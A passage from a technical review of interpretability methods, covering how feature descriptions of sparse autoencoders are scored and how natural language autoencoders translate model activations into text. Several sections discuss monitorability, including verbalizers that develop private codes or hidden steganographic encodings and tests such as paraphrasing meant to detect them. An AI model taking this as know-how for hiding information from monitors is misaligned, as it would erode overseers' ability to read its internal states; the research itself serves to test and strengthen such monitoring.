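Some text nevertheless stayed coherent in an easier version of the experiment, where the simulator only had to pick out active features, and EleutherAI supplied their true strengths and left out the inactive ones. The simulator found most of the strongly active features, which contribute most to the reconstruction. Using only the strongest 20% of active features gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as using all of them, whereas a random selection had to include most of them to work as well. When the simulator missed some of the strongest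 features, KL divergence could exceed 10 nats, which means the model's predictions had little to do with the original ones. The coherent text is therefore evidence that the descriptions identify many of the important features, but it doesn't show that they could replace the encoder.

### Scoring without the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the judge needed the description to get that score. One control is to give the judge another feature's description, or none. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule that ignored the description and only checked whether the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on fuzzing questions for GPT-2 small. Language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. The rule probably did so well because the test's designers had centred the passages on tokens where the feature fired.

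This means that the test cannot show how much the descriptions contributed. It doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut, and their lower score suggests that they didn't use it fully. On natural passages without the cue, the average correlation was 0.331 when the simulator was given the real descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones, so it did get information from the descriptions, although 0.331 is modest.

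### Random networks and random dictionaries

Other controls replace what is being described. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. Scores fell nearly to chance when they instead fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word no longer had a consistent input.

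Features from the random networks mostly fired on one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks covered a wider range. Even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so a description such as "the word 'because'" could be true of one of its features. A high average score therefore cannot establish that an SAE has found something the model learned, though this result is not evidence that the descriptions are false.

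In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so the entries could still adjust somewhat. Its descriptions averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. In a stricter version with a frozen random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. These scores come from a balanced test of 50 firing and 50 non-firing passages. If a feature rarely fires, a description that scores 0.9 on this test could still produce more false alarms than correct detections in ordinary text. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

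Paulo and colleagues' intervention score, which concerns a feature's effect on the output, does separate trained from random SAEs. They strengthen the feature while the model writes and measure how much more likely a scorer finds the description after reading the altered text than after reading ordinary text. Trained SAEs scored higher than randomly initialised ones, and real descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Some features are also easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

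### Scores that change with the sample

Even without a shortcut, a single feature's score may not be repeatable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured repeatability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect repeatability, and estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

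| Score | After redrawing the examples | After rewording the description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.86 and 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.82 and 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 and 0.16 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when the wording changes, as they should, but they depend heavily on which examples the researchers sampled. Fuzzing scores are unreliable under both kinds of change, although they agreed well with human ratings in the earlier study.

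Averages over many features are much steadier. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated a standard test of descriptions five times on one SAE and obtained an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. However, Chanin could not reliably distinguish four similar SAE designs by their averages, because chance differences between training runs were too large. Chanin also could not check the average against artificial data with known features, because those features have no meaning that a description could state.

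A stable average score is little help for choosing particular features to study more closely. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample of examples, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as, or less than, ten randomly chosen features would.

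## How much of an activation survives translation into text and back?

A feature's label has to cover every activation in which the feature appears, so it cannot describe any one of them in detail. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method behind the paragraph about the rabbit poem, writes a new text for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and mention that Chalnev had independently arrived at a closely related one. An NLA's verbalizer writes the text, and its reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Both are modified copies of the model under study. Researchers can score the reconstructed vector by FVE, as they do for an SAE.

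### From vector to text and back

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that introduces a vector and asks for four or five short passages describing it. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace the vector the model would normally look up for it with the activation. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, sampling from its own probabilities.

Before inserting the activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale it to a fixed length. For open models, this length is much greater than that of an ordinary token's vector. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. Their rule of thumb is to choose a length greater than that of about three quarters of the target model's activations at the layer it was taken from.

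The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the original activation. It reads the text inside another fixed prompt, and its activation at the last token, r, is the raw material for the reconstruction. But r is the model's state after reading a description, whereas the target is its state after reading the original passage. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that these lie in different regions of the same space. A learned matrix W and offset b carry one region into the other:

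x̂ = W r + b.

The error is the squared distance between x̂ and the activation x after x is scaled to length 1, so the activation's original length does not affect the error.

### Starting from guesses

Untrained copies of the model cannot translate an activation into text and back. A language model's ordinary training never puts a late-layer activation where a token's vector should be, so an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised examples. They cut passages off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read the passage and name the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Claude never receives the activation, so its summary is an informed guess about what the activation contains.

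One of these passages, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-name at "Annals of the Jos". Claude notes in its summary that "Joseon" needs completing, that the story is moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the style is that of a formal chronicle. The verbalizer learns to write such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.

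This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half of what the finished NLAs reach. Text that imitates guesses about the passage can therefore achieve a good part of the final score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their instructions to Claude are deliberately leading and must introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with headings persists through the rest of training.

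### Learning from the reconstruction error

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which no longer uses Claude's summaries. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and the reconstructor turns each text into a vector. If four texts lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes texts like the first more likely and texts like the last less likely. This trial and error is needed because text is made of separate tokens, so training can't directly calculate how to change the verbalizer's weights to reduce the error. It can for an SAE, whose code changes smoothly with its weights.

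The same step also trains the reconstructor, by ordinary regression, to bring its output for each text closer to the true activation. The two halves adapt to each other, so an FVE measures how well they work together.

The verbalizer's training maximises, on average,

−log ‖x − x̂‖² − β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after the supervised stage).

Because of the logarithm in the first term, halving an error adds the same reward whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because a few extremely long activations in Google's Gemma-3-27B produced very large errors. Scaling activations to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. Two NLAs with equal scores can therefore differ a good deal in how readable their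 text is.

The second term, weighted by β, is the penalty that keeps the text readable. It grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised stage. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE had gone up. The penalty discourages this kind of drift, but fluent sentences could still contain a hidden code.

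*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes the amount of training used for Qwen3-8B, another of Alibaba's open models. The supervised stage used activations from five positions in each of 100,000 documents. Reinforcement learning then ran for 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight texts per activation, or about a million texts in total.

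### Reconstruction scores and their cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. Results for open models are similar. The model card for kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training data. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

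| Model | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 0.75 |

An FVE score can be converted into an angle between an activation and its reconstruction. Suppose that activations are scaled to length 1 and that their average has length 0.5. Always guessing this average gives a mean squared error of 0.75. An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of that error, about 0.19, which corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees if the reconstruction also has length 1. The reconstruction then points in roughly the right direction but is still clearly off.

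Small differences between the rows mean little because the NLAs read different layers and the researchers used different mixtures of text. About 95% of the text for the Claude versions resembled ordinary pretraining data, while half of the activations for the released open versions came from chats.

The Gemma figures in the table come from 1.5 days of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the supervised stage. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report 0.75 to 0.80 for the released NLAs, which include one for Gemma-3-27B. Either the released Gemma NLA was trained for more than 1.5 days or the two sets of figures come from different text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain takes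 more steps than the last. If going from 200 to 400 steps adds 0.05, the next 0.05 takes another 400.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The Claude versions write about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard transcripts of about 10,000 tokens as the practical limit for reading every token.

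Even a complete set of descriptions would cover only one layer. For the three Claude NLAs in the table, that layer is about two thirds of the way through the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that descriptions of a single layer omit whatever the model encodes at other layers. Bazzani and Mossing give an example from versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a word secret. For six of these versions, an NLA trained only on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer.

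### Five tests with known answers

A rise in FVE shows that the reconstructor recovers more information from the text, but another reader might not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore devised five tests in which they could predict some of the information in an activation, and had a language model check the verbalizer's text for it.

In the classification test, the reader answers questions about known properties of the passage. In suffix selection, the reader chooses how the passage really continued. Lek and colleagues built their own version because the original code is unreleased, and they offer ten continuations of 32 tokens each. A third test, CoT Hints, uses transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to one option in each. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the square marks the correct option throughout some transcripts and a wrong option throughout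 others, and the reader should be able to tell which from the text. The researchers also tested for traits of the user that the context implies, such as gender or occupation, and for whether the model had answered as it did out of ethical concern.

Scores on all five tests rose with FVE for all three Claude models. According to Lek and colleagues, the Claude NLAs scored about 78% to 86% on classification and 93% to 98% on suffix selection. Some of the gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 version rose only from 83% to 86% on classification while its FVE increased substantially. Perhaps many classification questions can be answered from a summary of a passage's subject and style, which the guessed summaries already covered.

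The Opus 4.6 version also had a lower FVE than both Haiku versions throughout training, but it had the best results on four of the five tests. Both can be true because FVE is a share of each model's own variance. If a larger model's activations hold more detail, a text can convey more facts about them and still leave a larger share unexplained. A more capable verbalizer may also put the same information more clearly or add correct inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison, since the three NLAs had different training budgets and target models. But the comparison does show that the NLA with the higher FVE is not necessarily the more informative one when the target models differ.

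The tests are also undemanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full prompt would do well on all five, so they use the tests to compare NLAs, especially at different points in training.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Chalnev, 2026) reports another kind of test, in which the text is used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates. The success rate was 95.7%. Picking one of 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of information, far less than even a short paragraph can hold, so the test is less demanding than it sounds.

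### What 150 tokens can hold

Knowing how much information a paragraph can hold also helps in interpreting the reconstruction scores. The following rough estimate does not come from any of these papers. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers, which take 57,344 bits to store at 16 bits each. A token chosen freely from the model's vocabulary of about 152,000 carries at most log₂ 152,000, or about 17.2 bits. Bazzani and Mossing limit the text to 150 tokens for Qwen3-8B. If the same limit applies to Qwen2.5-7B, the text can carry at most about 2,580 bits.

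Suppose the activation's variance were Gaussian and spread evenly over 3,584 independent directions. Each direction would get 0.72 bits, and by the Gaussian formula the best possible score would be

FVE = 1 − 2^(−2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.63.

Text could reach this ceiling only if all 152,000 tokens were equally likely at every position, which would make it look like gibberish. Most tokens in fluent English are fairly predictable from the words before them. At 3 bits per token, a plausible round figure for such text, 150 tokens carry 450 bits.

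| Text | Bits | Highest FVE with even Gaussian variance |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens at 3 bits each | 450 | 0.16 |
| 500 tokens at 3 bits each | 1,500 | 0.44 |
| 150 tokens at 17.2 bits each | 2,580 | 0.63 |
| About 1,200 tokens at 3 bits each | 3,584 | 0.75 |

Even 3 bits may be an overestimate, because the verbalizer samples its words. Two texts for the same activation will differ, and the wording that varies by chance carries no information about the activation.

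The reported 0.75 is far above what readable text could achieve under these assumptions. This gap does not depend much on the assumed length. The 0.63 ceiling does, because about 210 tokens at full capacity would be enough to reach 0.75. Activations must therefore be highly structured and contain much less information than 3,584 independent numbers would.

Uneven variance could account for the whole gap. Suppose a tenth of the directions, about 358, share 90% of the variance equally, and the rest share the other 10%. The best code uses all 450 bits on the 358 directions, at about 1.26 bits each. That explains 82% of their variance, for a total FVE of 0.74. Ordinary English would then be enough to reach roughly the reported score, but the text would contain nothing about the other 3,226 directions. Scaling each activation to length 1 does not make the variance even, though it does stop a few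 very long activations from dominating it, as they did in the SAE experiments on the same model.

The reconstructor also supplies structure that the text does not contain. Bazzani and Mossing trained one that received only the last 12 tokens of the original passage, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. Twelve tokens carry at most about 207 bits. If the activations were Gaussian with variance spread evenly over Qwen3-8B's 4,096 directions, 207 bits would allow an FVE of only 0.07.

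Twelve tokens are enough for 0.64 because the reconstructor starts out as a copy of the layers that produced the activation. Given a piece of the passage, it can repeat much of the original computation, just as a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could recompute activations from the passage alone. The reconstructor's weights already encode what activations look like, so the text only has to indicate which one to produce. A person reading the text does not have those weights, so an FVE of 0.75 does not mean that the reader has learned three quarters of what the activation contains.

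## Does a good reconstruction show that the text is true?

A high FVE does not show that the text is true either. Suppose every passage is about cats or dogs, and a verbalizer writes "dogs" for passages about cats and "cats" for passages about dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it will learn to turn "dogs" into the activation for cats, and vice versa. Every reconstruction is then perfect even though every text is false. Even Shannon's measure would show no loss, because swapping two labels does not change how much information they carry.

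NLA training allows this because the reconstruction reward depends on the text only through the vector the reconstructor makes from it. Two texts that lead to the same vector get the same reward, even if one is true and the other is false. Adding a false claim to a good text therefore lowers the reward only if the claim moves the vector away from the activation or takes up space that more useful words could have filled.

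To study how often the text is false, researchers have mostly looked at its claims about the prompt, which they can check.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can never certify an explanation, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their example, a text describes an activation as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the activation. Someone could then delete the second part, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. A researcher could distinguish these versions by altering the activation, because they predict different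 effects on the model's behaviour.

The argument rests on an idealised case, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* provides measurements that support it. There, the reconstruction misses the true activation by 22 degrees to begin with. Changing one token of the text moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. A small sideways step hardly changes the distance to the target:

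√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06.

A fluent text with a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, whereas the text for a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees, about 400 times as much. The score can therefore work very well for matching a text to its activation but be nearly useless for checking one claim in that text.

Šekrst and Geld overstate their case when they conclude that the score is completely insensitive to what a text says an activation does. They concede in a footnote that such words can move the reconstruction. In one of Anthropic's experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the text moved it enough to alter the model's answers. They reply that the new word picks out a different region of activation space, and that the score counts this movement whether or not the description is true. That is fair, but it leaves open whether true words usually move the reconstruction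 closer to the activation than false ones do. If they did so reliably, the score would still be useful evidence of truth.

Šekrst and Geld would count NLA texts as evidence under three conditions. First, researchers should test a sample of the claims about an activation's role by intervening on the model. Second, they should report those claims separately from words that only identify the activation. Third, they should demand more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences, and publish the rate of false claims alongside FVE. Šekrst and Geld also cautiously assume that uncheckable claims are false at least as often as checkable ones.

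### Themes, names and details

To find out which claims are false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge each one. Some claims concerned the theme of a passage, such as the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Others named an entity, such as a particular king, or gave a specific detail, such as a quotation. The judge found support for themes more often than for details, and another research group puts the share supported at 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

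Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. A reader who used this claim only to infer the general subject would infer it correctly.

True claims were also more likely to recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often a claim made at the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. In practice they trust repeated themes more than isolated details. Repetition is only moderate evidence, though. If 30% of claims were true, and 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones recurred, a recurring claim would be true 56% of the time. Neighbouring activations also come from nearly the same text and pass through the same verbalizer, so a systematic mistake can recur.

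Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held on average but were noisy for individual passages, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on a single claim.

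Šekrst and Geld argue that the second pattern is evidence that the score measures closeness to the subject, because if it measured truth, all false claims would do equally badly. But a false claim can have true implications. Naming the wrong Joseon king still implies that the passage is about Joseon, so a reconstructor that relied only on true implications would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, a claim can be false as written and still help the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

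If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, we might expect further training to make false claims less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and took this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably does not directly encourage them. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They suggest this happens because training rewards any text that helps to recover the activation, whether or not the passage supports it.

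### Training that starts from false summaries

An NLA first learns to write from Claude's guesses, so its claims might depend on how good those guesses were. The group that reported the percentages above tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the original number. Their control, which started from ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70.

The researchers first added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead added a love of Carthage throughout the summaries, mentions fell to 9% of texts within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. They attribute this to the 150-token limit on the texts, since words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstruction. Reinforcement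 learning therefore does remove some false material, but only if that material doesn't help the reconstructor.

The group then told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. In its summary of an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Once the NLA was trained, Claude Opus 4.8 split its texts for 1,000 new passages into claims and checked each claim against its passage. The group calls a claim plausible if it is true of the passage.

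| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up in FVE, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The control's claims also became less plausible during reinforcement learning, while its FVE rose. FVE can therefore improve while the text becomes less true, even when training starts from reasonable guesses.

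One test passage broke off while recommending a "manual exer" after a session on a squat machine. The control's text described marketing for exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the other NLA's text described a book about exercise programmes. Both got the general subject and the final fragment right, but nearly everything else wrong.

The group offers two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true words account for most of it. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly. In earlier tests, removing the last of a text's three paragraphs had ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had hardly any effect. *some observations about nla explanations* suggests that this is because the last paragraph discusses the final token, which probably matters more to the reconstruction than general remarks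 do. An NLA that the group trained on last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor that Bazzani and Mossing trained on the last 12 tokens alone also supports this explanation.

The second explanation is that the false claims themselves carry information. Claude might make up different falsehoods for different kinds of passage, and the reconstructor could learn the pattern, as in the example of the cats and dogs. The group compares this to subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on another model's preferences among numbers also picks up that model's preference for an animal. Both explanations could be partly right. Deleting the false claims would help to distinguish them, because FVE should hardly change if the claims are filler and should fall if the claims work as a code.

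The percentages need some caution. The 0.7% figure seems very low, since a text that quotes the last word correctly contains something true. The judge may have counted a correct quotation within a wrong prediction as part of a false claim. The group also tested only one small, fairly old model and had limited data. Its best NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic's had a lower FVE (0.61), but different judges graded the two. A larger model might do better from the same false start. Still, this one case shows that a reasonably high FVE doesn't guarantee that even one claim in ten is true.

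### Altering one claim at a time

Deleting a claim removes its subject along with its specific content. A more precise test changes only the specific content, for example from "a recipe from Naples" to "a recipe from Lyon". A claim is grounded if this change makes the reconstruction worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applied the test to 1,517 specific claims written by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

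Dingeto scores reconstructions by

r = (cos(x̂, x) − c₀) / (1 − c₀),

where c₀ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that do not belong together. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. The unaltered texts averaged 0.84. The share of grounded claims depends on how large a fall in the score counts:

| Fall required | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
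| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits. Its other edits usually rewrote nearby words too, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The figures in the table come from an editor that made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto regards the 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to a text's content. In one control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. Repetition could hide more grounded claims. For example, the text about the rabbit poem mentions the rabbit many times, so changing one mention leaves the others for the reconstructor to use.

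Much of the specific content may never have been in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts with a chance-corrected accuracy of about 6%, compared with 18% for the passage's general meaning. Dingeto concludes that the specifics are largely absent, although linear probes could miss facts stored nonlinearly. A verbalizer without access to a name or quotation can only omit it or guess, and it presumably guesses, because it was trained on summaries full of quotations and examples.

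A claim that is not grounded can still be true. "Naples" could be correct even if replacing it with "Lyon" doesn't change the reconstruction. The 2% figure therefore means that the score provides almost no evidence about individual claims, not that only 2% of them are true.

### Private codes and an independent reconstructor

Grounded claims can also be false. Dingeto studied this by training small transformers on 120,000 invented stories, for which the truth is known exactly. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the first three slots but before the last two, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending.

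One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The NLA's text scored 0.94, well above the average, with only one correct slot:

| Slot | Story | NLA text | Fall in score when altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" mattered most, although the story had not yet reached the activity. The verbalizer and reconstructor had evidently learned to use it to signal something else. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found one in each of the five standard training runs.

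An independent reconstructor can expose a private code. In the example of the cats and dogs, a reconstructor trained separately on truthful descriptions would turn "dogs" into an activation for dogs, and the swapped texts would score badly. Dingeto trained a reconstructor that had never seen the original pair's texts. In slots that held codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

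These stories are much simpler than ordinary text, with small vocabularies and fixed templates. But Dingeto found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Of the words the verbalizer listed as being in the passage, 48% were grounded but only 6% were true.

### What paraphrasing can detect

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Claude NLAs for steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, by rewriting the texts before passing them to the reconstructor. Rewriting would destroy any information that depended on an odd choice of words or their order. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence of steganography.

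Dingeto's results for the released Qwen NLA agree with this:

| Change to the text | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The score depends mainly on what the words mean. This can be true even though few of the claims are grounded, if many words each suggest the same general subject. Changing one name leaves the subject clear, but masking all the content words removes it.

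These tests are good evidence against codes that rely on exact wording, but they cannot rule out codes that rely on false meanings. If a verbalizer writes "dogs" for cats, a paraphrase will still mention dogs and a French translation will use "chiens", and the original reconstructor can decode both. A false story about Portuguese fishing villages would also survive paraphrasing. An independent reconstructor is a better test for this kind of code, but Dingeto's results with one come from the invented stories.

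Two other rewrites did lower FVE substantially in Anthropic's tests. One cut each text to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably point out that both remove information, so a drop was to be expected. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one must be false, so the drop after the second rewrite may mean that some false claims were helping the reconstructor.

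The ordinary recipe offers some protection against such codes. Claude's initial summaries are mostly attempts to describe the passage truthfully, and the KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to them. The experiment with false summaries removed this protection, because it taught both halves to use false descriptions from the start.

### Rewarding true claims

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the Qwen NLA's verbalizer for grounded claims. Both raised the score used as the reward, but the separate audit found no increase in grounding. The verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what the reward counted. Using a judge to choose the most truthful of five texts also helped only a little, reducing the share of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%.

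Dingeto's own solution is to add linear predictors while the target model is learning to predict text. The predictors are trained to read chosen facts from the model's activations, which encourages the model to keep those facts easy to read. In the invented stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and developed no private codes. In Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6% to about 45%, and any increase in the model's ordinary loss was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it changes the model under study. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors.

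Bazzani and Mossing instead reward the verbalizer directly for true claims. They took three NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had completed 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more. In this final phase, Claude Opus 4.8 read the passage and four continuations sampled from the model, then gave each NLA text an accuracy score s from 1 to 9. The reward became

reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4,

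with the second term introduced gradually. They chose the weight 0.0213 so that the judge's scores would account for about half of the variation in the reward.

The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, and most other test results did not get noticeably worse. Opus 4.8 also judged the final accuracy, so some of the gain could come from learning what this judge accepts.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing had earlier penalised false claims throughout training, the texts became vague. For example, one passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the penalty mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. The second text is more accurate but gives the reader less to check. When the penalty was limited to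 the short final phase, the judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

This training covers only claims that the judge can compare with the passage or its likely continuations. It neither rewards nor penalises claims about the model's internal state. The final phase also made the NLAs worse at reporting concepts that researchers had added to the activations. Those concepts were not in the passage, so a verbalizer that had learned to write only what a passage supports might well leave them out.

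## Does the text report the model's state or only its prompt?

A researcher who already has the prompt learns nothing about the model from a text that correctly describes the prompt as a couplet about a carrot. NLAs are interesting mainly for claims about what the model has added, such as a planned rhyme or a suspicion that someone is testing it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers.

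An activation encodes much of the preceding text, so a verbalizer, which is itself a language model, could recover part of the prompt and add related facts. Suppose a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and the verbalizer writes that the model is thinking of Paris. The model may have represented Paris, or the verbalizer may have recovered "Eiffel Tower" and added Paris from its own knowledge. An NLA's verbalizer usually has the same knowledge as the model it was copied from, so the text would look the same in either case.

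Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the prompt word for word. The NLAs' texts are shorter than 500 tokens, so they can't copy in full the many training passages that are longer. With so little space, describing the model's processing might help reconstruction more than quoting does. However, Bazzani and Mossing's results with only the last 12 tokens suggest that an NLA can get much of the reward from even a short quotation.

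### Answering without the activation

Li and colleagues tested two older methods in which a verbalizer answers a question about activations instead of writing a free description. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model while it processes the question, and usually needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions and answers, and gives it the activations of every prompt token at one layer. In the main experiments, the target model and the verbalizer started from the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B.

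The questions came from a dataset that earlier studies had used to evaluate these methods. In one example, the prompt mentions the United States and the question asks for the country's currency. An answer counted as correct if "dollar" appeared in its first 20 tokens. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text of the prompt and the question, without any activations. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

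| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Prompt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the control on average, even though the scoring favoured Patchscopes. Patchscopes inserts the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn, and its answer counted as correct if any of the outputs contained the right word.

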